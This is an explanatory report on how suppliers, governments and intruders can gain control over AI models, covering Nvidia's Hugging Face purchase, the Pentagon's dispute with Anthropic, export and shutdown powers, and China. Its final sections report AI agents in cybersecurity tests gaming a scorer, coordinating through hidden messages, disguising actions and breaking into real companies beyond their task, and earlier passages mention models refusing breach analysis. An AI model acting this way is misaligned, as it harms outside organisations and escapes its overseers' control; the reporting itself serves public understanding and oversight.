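Hugging Face, a different type of supplier, runs the best-known site for sharing open-weight models, with more than three million models and 18 million users, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). On 3 September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. It expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. A year earlier, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia. Lilly (2026) recalls in *It's Official* that Delangue considers concentration of power the biggest risk in AI.

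The owner of such a site can delete a model, rank it low in search results or refuse to accept the next version. For a popular open-weight model this is mostly a nuisance, because anyone with a copy can post it elsewhere if the licence allows. Private files are more exposed, because companies also store unreleased models on Hugging Face, and unless they encrypt the files themselves, whoever runs the servers is technically able to read them. The owner would have to break its promises to do so, and would lose many customers if they found out.

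Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that Hugging Face will keep supporting models from every developer and chips from every maker. Critics quoted by The Indian Express say Nvidia could still make the site's models run fastest on its own chips without breaking his promise as worded. Justice Department officials have asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Such questions are routine in a large merger and need not lead to a lawsuit.

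After AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, commercial models refused to help the company analyse the breach, presumably because records of an attack look like instructions for one. Delangue said the company used Nvidia's version of a Chinese open-weight model instead, according to Insider.gr's *Η Nvidia εξαγοράζει τη Hugging Face έναντι 12,9 δισ. δολαρίων*. Although no supplier had decided to cut off Hugging Face, an automatic refusal has the same effect in an emergency. A company with its own copy of an open-weight model can apply its own rules.

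### What restrains a supplier

A host that cuts off a developer loses a customer. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that SpaceX earned 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue from one unnamed customer, which a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg was Anthropic. If SpaceX broke its contract with Anthropic, it would also alarm Google, which pays SpaceX about $920 million a month. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, so cutting it off would damage their own investment. But these losses deter a host less when chips are scarce, because it can rent the same machines to somebody else or train its own models on them.

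Contract damages are a smaller deterrent than they seem. Cloud contracts commonly cap what the host must pay and exclude the customer's lost profits, and a court might not order the host to restore service while the case is pending. Amazon suspended the social network Parler in January 2021, saying that Parler had failed to remove violent posts. A federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore service, and Parler was offline for about five weeks before it returned with another host. A leading AI developer would find it much harder to move, since few companies have hundreds of thousands of spare chips.

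US competition law mostly leaves companies free to choose their customers. The Supreme Court made an exception in *Aspen Skiing* (1985), where a dominant ski company ended a profitable arrangement with a smaller competitor, but in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) it described that case as near the outer limit of liability. A developer suing its host for dropping it would have to show that the host had monopoly power, which is difficult while several large cloud companies compete. Nvidia is more exposed to such a claim than any host. European law is somewhat stricter with dominant companies that withhold something their competitors can't do without. The EU's Data Act also requires cloud companies to help customers switch providers, but it doesn't require a host to keep a customer it wants to drop.

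A developer's best protection is to have several suppliers. Anthropic has four large hosts, so it can lose one and continue at reduced capacity. It has also begun leasing chips directly and placing them in data centres that others operate for it, as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* describes. But Google's and Amazon's own chips need different software from Nvidia's, so a developer can't move everything between them quickly. Each additional host is also another place where thieves could try to steal the weights. And if all the hosts use Nvidia's chips, the developer still depends on Nvidia.

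### Refusing to deal and taking control

If SpaceX gives Anthropic notice in January 2027 and takes its machines back in April, it will be using a right that Anthropic granted. That would be a refusal to deal, as OpenAI's cut-off of Cursor would have been. If SpaceX instead switched the machines off during the fixed period, with no grounds in the contract, that would be unilateral acquisition.

Threats to cut off service are harder to classify. Suppose a host says it will stop providing service unless the developer grants it a licence to the developer's model. If the contract has two years left to run, the developer's consent is not freely given. US courts apply a similar rule, called economic duress, which can release a company from an agreement it made under a wrongful threat when it had no reasonable alternative. If the host may lawfully leave on 90 days' notice, the same demand is only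 hard bargaining. A short notice period therefore lets a host lawfully demand new terms, including access to the weights, whenever the developer can't spare the machines.

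## Control taken by governments

A government can make it illegal for a developer to refuse its demands, which gives it more power than a supplier has by withholding service. Most state control is milder than this. The table lists the main methods, starting with the one that gives officials the least control.

| Method | What the government does | Powers it can gain over a model |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing pressure | Buys only on its own terms and tells its contractors to do the same | None, unless the developer gives in |
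| Orders about access | Forbids the developer to serve certain users, or makes it switch a model off | Exclude or stop |
| Compelled supply | Makes the developer accept a contract | Run, and perhaps change |
| Equity stakes | Becomes a shareholder, sometimes with a veto | Whatever the terms of the shares allow |
| Seizure | Takes over the company or its property | All four |

### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

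In July 2025 four American AI companies, including Anthropic, signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with the US Defense Department, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho of the Congressional Research Service. The military and the intelligence agencies reportedly used Claude for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. Anthropic's terms banned two uses: fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered current models too unreliable, and mass surveillance of Americans, which it regarded as a violation of their rights.

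In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all Defense Department AI contracts allow "any lawful use" of a model. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to agree. He threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 US law that lets the president give defence orders priority and direct some private production. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

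The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security, and that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with it. The department made the designation under two laws, a military procurement law (section 3252) and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, dates Hegseth's formal decision under the 2018 act to 3 March. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

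Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation in March and struck it down on 27 August. She found that the department had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that she also ruled that section 3252 covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", which doesn't describe a company openly enforcing its contract.

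On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The 2018 act is wider, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that its motive made no difference.

The Pentagon's strongest argument is that commanders who rely on a model need to know it will work. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Claude had already refused tasks from government users, and that the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract barred its use in an overseas military operation. The court's majority accepted Hegseth's warning that an overly restricted model could shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation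 to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon also objects in principle to a private company deciding what the armed forces may do. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said after the ruling that no company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command".

Anthropic could reply that the Pentagon had accepted its terms when it signed the contract. The department could also buy from others, and by 1 May it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had passed the 2018 act to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to deal with an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must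 accept the secretary's demands or risk being named a national security threat. CCIA, a technology industry association, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

The two sides disagree on how much Anthropic forbids. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the company as saying it offered to drop every restriction except the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Michael told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms also rule out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). If he is right, the military has much more reason to look elsewhere. But the same account reports that the Pentagon used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, which is hard to reconcile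 with the claim that the model was too risky to keep.

The designation stands for now, but Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

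In December the government restricted the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence*, Howard and Lerman (2026) see this as a sign that supply-chain powers are becoming a more important tool. As a foreign company, DeepSeek is much closer to the kind of target Henderson thought Congress had in mind.

The Pentagon gained none of the four powers over Claude, because Anthropic refused and kept its restrictions. It can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it, which is mostly a customer's choice about what to buy. But Hegseth's wider announcement, which Lin's ruling blocked, would have given one official part of the power to exclude, by letting that official decide whether any company that sells to the military could also be Anthropic's customer.

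If Anthropic had given in, its consent would have been free only if the threats were lawful. A company has no right to a Pentagon contract, so losing one is an ordinary consequence of refusing. But it does have a right to sell to private customers for non-military work, and a board that agrees in order to keep those customers hasn't agreed freely. The September ruling makes one of the threats lawful, so future consent looks freer under this test.

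Purchasing pressure works poorly against a company with many other customers. When the dispute began, Anthropic's revenue was running at $14 billion a year, 70 times the maximum value of its Pentagon contract, and by May it had passed $47 billion. The day after Trump's order, Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store. Anthropic estimates that the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but no court has tested that estimate. A developer that sold mainly to the military would have found it much harder to refuse.

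### The June 2026 export order

Anthropic released two new models on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 went to a small group of companies that defend computer networks and infrastructure, and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, went to the public. On 12 June the Commerce Department reportedly told Anthropic to stop giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic then switched both models off for all customers, including Americans. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access.

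The order relied on export controls, which normally restrict shipments abroad. American law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. A company that sells online rarely knows its users' nationalities, and its American business customers may have foreign staff. This is probably why Anthropic didn't try to serve only Americans.

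The government gained part of the power to exclude. In practice the order also stopped both models for 18 days, although nobody had ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans. Officials didn't gain the power to run or change either model, and the weights stayed with Anthropic.

Cooperating with the government had not protected Anthropic. Harris and Cho report that it released Mythos 5 "in collaboration" with the US government three days before the order. On 2 June Trump had signed an executive order to set up a voluntary system for evaluating the most advanced models, but a developer could take part in such a system and still suddenly lose its market.

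Courts offer less protection here than in the Pentagon dispute. Congress exempted most decisions under its 2018 export-control law from the ordinary rules that let companies challenge federal agencies in court. A developer could still argue that an order violated the Constitution, but it would probably lose weeks of sales before a judge decided.

### Emergency shutdown powers

California is considering a power to shut down models because of what they are doing, whereas the June order restricted two models because of who might use them. Governor Gavin Newsom presented the proposal on 18 November 2026, the same week the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) describes a system with several levels of intervention rather than a simple off switch.

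The developer would have the first duty to contain its model. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, the state would intervene only if a grave danger arose, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack, and the developer couldn't or wouldn't act. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* sets out the procedure:

- Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people will lose control of the model.
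- Their order would take effect at once, and the developer would have to obey it while asking a court to suspend it.
- They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the danger, and lift the order once the danger had passed.
- The state's emergency services office would then investigate what had happened.

Developers would have to prepare for such an order with their cloud hosts. Their plans would cover halting training, disabling agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) and restricting access. Independent testers would check the plans regularly. Companies would also have to report most serious incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

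None of this is law. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. The four experts who advised Newsom include Gillian Hadfield, who formerly advised Anthropic on its trust.

Parag Amin, a lawyer whom Newsweek consulted, compares a required off switch to a required fire extinguisher. The comparison suits the duty to have a shutdown plan better than it suits the state's power to order a shutdown, because the owner of a building decides when to use the extinguisher.

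The harder problem is deciding when the danger is great enough. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* identifies three proposals from California and Congress in a single week, and criticises them all for assuming that somebody can recognise an imminent catastrophe. Officials who wait for certainty may act too late. If they act on a false alarm, they interrupt a service that millions of people use, and a court can correct the mistake only afterwards. The requirement to use the least restrictive measure limits the damage if officials understand the system well enough to identify that measure.

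The power to stop a model would also work on only some copies. According to Al Bayan, the state's own report acknowledges that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable. A shutdown order would be less effective against a thief or a user of open weights than against a developer that keeps its weights private. California might also have to defend its law against the federal government, which set up a task force in December 2025 to challenge state laws on AI.

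Some developers want governments to be able to block dangerous models. A company that supports a law granting this power may still object to an order against its own model, and the order would then meet the definition of unilateral acquisition.

### The Defense Production Act

The US government could use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to force a developer to provide a model. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three parts of the DPA that remain in force. Title I lets the president compel companies to fill defence orders. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains definitions and general powers, including the power to gather information, which President Biden used in 2023 to require AI companies to report on how they trained and tested their models.

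In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) writes that Hegseth's threat of 24 February probably referred to Title I of the Act. He distinguishes two powers in it. Under the *priority power*, a developer with too few chips to serve everyone must process the government's requests before those of its other customers. The government uses this power routinely, including for software, and its legality is well established. The government still uses the model on the terms other customers accept.

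Title I also lets the president require a company to accept a contract and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. During the Korean War, officials used this *allocation power* to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. They have rarely used it since, so courts have had little chance to define its limits. An official could try to allocate computing power as well as models. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, the president uses the act to transfer rival companies' computing power to a single developer.

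The president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't meet its needs in another way without causing hardship in the civilian market. Chips have been scarce for years, but a model is harder to describe as scarce because copying it costs almost nothing.

### Two demands under the act

What the act allows depends on what the government asks for. Rozenshtein examines two demands that Hegseth might have made.

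The milder demand is for *the same model without contractual limits*. The government would argue that Anthropic already sells this product, since the weights and abilities stay the same and only the conditions of sale change. The allocation power supports this argument because Congress worded the president's authority to set conditions very broadly. The priority power supports it less, because the regulations under it let a company reject a buyer who won't meet the company's regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

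Anthropic would reply that its restrictions are part of the service and that it sells Claude to no one without them. On that view, the government would be ordering a new product. Some federal agencies believe the act allows such orders, but James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, thinks Congress would have had to authorize them clearly. The regulations let companies reject orders for items they don't supply. Courts are also suspicious when officials claim a vast power based on an ambiguous law.

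Rozenshtein thinks the argument is close but leans slightly towards the government because the allocation power is so broad. Anthropic may have weakened its position further by writing a special usage policy for the government and offering to give up most of its restrictions, which makes its terms look negotiable rather than a fixed part of the product. Anthropic could answer that it has never negotiated over the remaining two restrictions.

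A more extreme demand would be *a forced retraining*, in which Anthropic had to remove the restrictions it had trained into Claude. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the government could argue that retraining is a "service" under the DPA, which defines the term to include developing critical technology. Courts might still refuse to enforce the demand. In 2016 a federal magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone. The government's position would be stronger under the DPA, because the law it relied on in the Apple case gave it no specific power to compel production, but both cases concern an order to build something that defeats the company's own safeguards.

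Forced retraining may also restrict a developer's free speech. If a developer's choices in training are editorial decisions, like a newspaper's choice of articles, an order to reverse them forces the company to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court accepted in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some decisions about which posts to show users are protected speech, but several justices doubted how far this protection extends. No court has settled whether it covers training a model.

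The milder demand might not give the Pentagon what it wants, because Claude might still refuse the tasks even if a court ordered Anthropic to drop the two bans from its contract. Katsas based his ruling partly on Anthropic's ability to enforce its terms through training. The government would then have to ask for retraining, where its legal case is weaker and where it would need skilled and willing engineers. It can fine a company but can't stop the staff from quitting, and OpenAI's employees quickly threatened to leave together in 2023.

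If the government got the contract terms it demanded, it could run the model for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic could no longer stop the model for that one customer. A retraining order would also let the government change the model. Neither demand would necessarily give the government the weights. A developer that sells only access through its servers could argue that a copy of the weights is a separate item that it doesn't supply.

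Hegseth never had to make these arguments, because he turned to the supply-chain designations instead. Rozenshtein expects that a company facing a formal DPA order would obey under protest, since refusal is a crime, and immediately ask a court to suspend the order. The threat alone can work if it makes a company's board give in. Rozenshtein also points out that the DPA threat was inconsistent with the designation, because the threat implied that the military couldn't do without Claude, while the designation implied that Claude wasn't safe to use.

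### Whether the act is still in force

Most of the DPA was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* reports that on 3 September Trump signed a temporary spending law that also extended several programmes, including those for defence production. The draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the DPA's expiry date to 11 December. Congress has kept renewing the act for short periods while it considers a longer extension.

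A bill to extend the Defense Production Act until 2031 passed a House committee by 41 votes to none in April, but by August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. The bill would let the president use Title I's priority power only during a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. This limit would have made Hegseth's threat at most slightly harder to carry out, because presidents can declare national emergencies on their own authority, and dozens are in force at any time.

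The government has used the Defense Production Act mainly to spend money. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists $42 million for a gas pipeline and up to $425 million for coal-fired power plants. These are Title III payments to willing companies. An administration that uses the act so freely for subsidies may also be more willing to use it to compel companies, but the payments don't show what a court would allow.

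### Government shareholdings

A government can also gain influence over a company by buying part of it. In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy about 10% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded the company but not yet paid. The government got no board seat and promised to vote with the directors on most matters.

Two weeks before the agreement, Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. Intel's board approved the deal, but it's hard to tell how freely it did so. If Intel had a right to the grants and officials made it give up shares to receive them, its consent fails the test. If the grants still depended on conditions Intel might not have met, the board was bargaining over money Intel didn't yet have a right to.

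A government's control over a company depends less on the size of its stake than on the rights attached to it. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the US government received a single *golden share*, which costs little but lets it veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or closing plants. A similar share in an AI developer could let officials block a model's release or the company's sale. It could also give them a say over training or the choice of customers, depending on its terms.

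Buying ordinary shares would give the government very little control over Anthropic. At the offer price of its November listing, the $1 billion that Congress set aside for DPA purchases in 2025 would buy less than a tenth of 1% of the company. The Defense Department has requested $30.4 billion for the act in 2027, mostly for such things as chemicals, minerals and munitions. Even the full amount would buy less than 3%, and Anthropic's voting rules would still leave the founders and the trust in charge. The company also has little need for the money. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* puts the proceeds of its listing at $81.3 billion.

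Supporters of public stakes argue that taxpayers should share in profits that depend partly on publicly funded research, and that a shareholder learns things a regulator might not. But a stake would give the government a conflict of interest, because it decides which models developers may export, which models the military buys and whether developers may merge. If it owned a tenth of one developer, it would profit from ruling against the others. The House bill to renew the DPA would set conditions on using the act to buy shares, which suggests that Congress takes such purchases seriously.

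### Constitutional limits on seizure

In April 1952, during the undeclared Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills because a strike was about to stop production. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that Truman had no authority to do it. No law gave him the power, and Congress had rejected a proposal to grant a similar power in 1947.

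Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case has become the usual guide to presidential power. Under it, a president's authority is strongest when Congress approves of the action, weakest when Congress opposes it, and uncertain when Congress has said nothing.

A president who seized an AI developer today would be in a weak legal position. The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. Older laws still let the president take over factories that refuse certain military orders. But Congress wrote them for manufacturers, and a court might well doubt that they cover a company whose main product is a file of model weights.

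Congress could grant the missing authority, and it can act quickly in a crisis. In July 2008 it passed a law that strengthened the government's powers over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. A federal regulator took control of both less than six weeks later.

Even with a valid law, the government would have to pay, because the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation, normally market value, when the government takes private property for public use. For Anthropic, that would be more than $1 trillion at its offer price. A temporary takeover also requires compensation. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court made the government compensate the owner of a coal mine it had seized and held for about five and a half months.

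The government might prefer to take only a copy of the weights. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment and that the right to exclude others is central to them. A developer could therefore claim compensation for copied weights even though it kept the original. The amount would be hard to calculate because the developer might keep nearly all its customers if the copy stayed locked in a government data centre, but its loss could be very large if the state gave the copy to a competitor.

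Courts rarely require compensation for restrictions on how a company uses its property. The state can usually forbid a developer from serving foreigners without paying for the lost sales, but it has to pay if it takes over the company. This gives officials a financial reason to restrict access to a developer's systems rather than take ownership of the company.

Freedom of speech limits the government's reasons for acting more than the methods it may use. Lin found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic partly for its public position, and quoted a wish to make an example of the company. In the case before it, the appeals court concluded instead that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. A seizure in retaliation for a company's views would invite the same challenge. But the state could retrain a model it lawfully owned without forcing a private company to express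 anything, so the free-speech objection to forced retraining would largely disappear.

### The case for and against nationalisation

The disputes of 2026 renewed an older debate about whether the state should own the leading developers. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running its own project to build highly advanced AI. He thought private companies couldn't protect such a system from foreign spies, and that no government would leave a decisive military technology to a start-up.

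Security is the best argument for public ownership, given RAND's view that reaching SL5 would probably require help from national security agencies. A single national project could also end the competition that tempts developers to release models before testing them properly. Another argument is accountability, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's founders. Michael's remark about the chain of command is a version of this argument.

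Opponents answer that elections are too weak a check when the state also runs the army and the police. As long as a private developer can refuse to let its model be used for mass surveillance, a government that wants such surveillance has to find another supplier or defend its demand in court. Under public ownership, an official could order it directly. The state would also be judging the safety of its own product, and nobody outside government would understand the model well enough to dispute that judgment.

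Public ownership might damage the AI projects a government takes over. Leading researchers earn far more than civil servants and could leave for competitors abroad. A merged project would put the best models in one place, where one mistake or one spy could compromise them all. Other countries could also see an American national project as a reason to build their own faster.

The government can also help protect a private company without owning it, by sharing intelligence, vetting staff and paying for guarded data centres. It already does some of this for weapons manufacturers. The Pentagon replaced Anthropic within about two months by turning to eight other companies, which weakens the claim that the state must own a developer to avoid depending on one, at least while several comparable models exist. That claim would become much stronger if one developer gained a long lead.

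Rozenshtein proposes that Congress write the rules for military AI, instead of leaving them to a contract between Hegseth and Amodei. A law on autonomous weapons and surveillance would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from. It would also address the objection that a private company is making public policy, while leaving the company privately owned. Congress hasn't passed such a law, which is partly why the dispute ended up in court.

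### How China directs its developers

The Chinese government can direct an AI company without owning it or invoking emergency powers. Since August 2023, developers of publicly available AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules also require answers to respect "core socialist values". Officials can therefore block a model's release, and developers adjust their models during training to get approval.

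The Chinese state also has influence inside companies. The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any workplace with at least three party members, though the influence of these organisations varies widely. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and received one of its three board seats. Like the US government's share in US Steel, the stake matters because of the rights attached to it.

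A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work and to keep what they know of it secret. Officials could use it to demand a copy of a developer's weights, and the developer could not lawfully tell its customers. The copy would let the state run and change the model without the public conflict that a DPA order would cause in the United States. Outsiders don't know whether officials have made such a demand.

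Officials can also put pressure on a developer through its staff and equipment. In 2025 news outlets reported that some DeepSeek employees had been asked to hand in their passports, and that regulators had told large technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips. Even a company that has left China can face such pressure, as the order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus shows.

China differs most from the United States in what a company can do after angering the government. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the stock-market listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin, after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech. Anthropic listed its shares about eight months after the Pentagon had designated it a security risk, while it was still suing the department. The June export order shows that Washington can act just as abruptly,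 but American companies can challenge such decisions in independent courts and criticise them in public.

Beijing's control has limits. Its campaign against large technology companies between 2020 and 2022 wiped out a great deal of their market value and discouraged investors, and officials later relaxed it. They now want the same industry to compete with American AI. They also can't withdraw the weights that DeepSeek, Alibaba and others have already released.

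## Break-ins by AI agents and hidden changes to a model

A government that wants control of a model usually has to tell the developer. An intruder can gain some of the same control secretly and use it without a copy of the weights.

### Using a model on its owner's servers

A deployment's administrators start and stop its servers, write the instructions the model receives and adjust the filters around it. Someone who breaks into an administrator's account can therefore use the model for their own tasks on the owner's chips, loosen the filters or shut the model down.

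Limiting outgoing data does little to prevent this, just as it does little to prevent distillation. But the intruder is vulnerable because everything happens on the owner's machines, where unexplained work occupies chips and leaves records. An owner who notices can cancel the stolen passwords and rebuild the servers.

If an intruder changes how a model tends to behave, the owner may go on selling the altered version long after the intruder has lost access. Only experiments have shown this so far, whereas AI agents broke into several companies in 2026.

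### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It ran them as agents, each in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to keep the agent away from the internet and other agents. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells, was also involved.

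OpenAI let three investigators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine its agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had accidentally given many agents impossible tasks. These agents looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

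Each agent's task was to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves a successful break-in. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything, but they expected the automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject flags obtained that way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, hoping to find other runs of the same test there. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the flags the agents already had would have passed.

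*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face, which explained the attack differently. It believed the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Hugging Face had reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, but the METR and Redwood team could also read the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked, so the team's account is the better evidence of motive. The same reasoning shows that the agents recognised the attack as outside their task. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined the attack anyway, because they expected it to help the others.

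The agents began with 14 users' credentials that were exposed on the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker to high-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging.

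Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the intruders tampered with public models or datasets, and the company found its published software clean. The only customer content the intruders opened was five datasets that appeared to be related to the test. One agent altered a private repository of Hugging Face's source code and proposed the change for adoption, but the change never became part of the company's software.

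OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. In May, agents started leaving one another messages during training. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the message board that agents were then using, and the people on call decided that the test could continue. On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator rights over the software store, and took the store offline. They resumed testing on 7 July, and a new message board appeared the next day. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, but OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that the agents were its own. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

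The independent investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, which agreed the questions with them in advance and could remove confidential material from their report. They had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. In roughly 7% of those transcripts, an agent had disguised some of its actions, though only in small tests that the investigators could recognise, and they may have missed better disguises. They did not examine the events in May or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, so the account of both relies on OpenAI's statements.

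### The Anthropic and Meta cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude broke into the systems of a total of three real organisations. The models were instructed to capture a flag in a fictional network and told that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that supplied the test environment.

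| Model | What it reached | What it did when the target began to look real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Credentials and several hundred rows of data from a company with the same name as the fictional target | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 real systems that ran a malicious package it had published, and further systems at a security company | Considered the possibility, then decided that it was in a simulation |
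| An internal research model | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Claude used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time it published had not noticed the break-ins.

Anthropic considers the incidents more an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. That is fair for the false statement about internet access, which would have misled a human tester too. The explanation fits Opus 4.7 less well, because the model recognised in all four runs that it was inside a real company and carried on. Anthropic also points out that its newest model behaved best, but admits that three uncontrolled cases can't establish a trend.

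Meta's case became public in August and also involved Irregular. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Meta as saying that an error by Irregular gave a model internet access, and that the model then exploited a flaw in another company's service. The model was reportedly Muse Spark 1.1. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed person who said that the model also changed the other company's internal systems, a claim that is not in Meta's statement.

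### Whether the developer acquired anything

There is no sign that the Claude and Muse models gained power over anyone else's AI model, so these cases fall outside the definition of unilateral acquisition. The attack on Hugging Face came closer, because the 14 exposed accounts had permission to write to the platform, which normally lets a user replace an account's published files, including models. The agents therefore probably had the power to change some other developers' models, although nobody has found that they used it.

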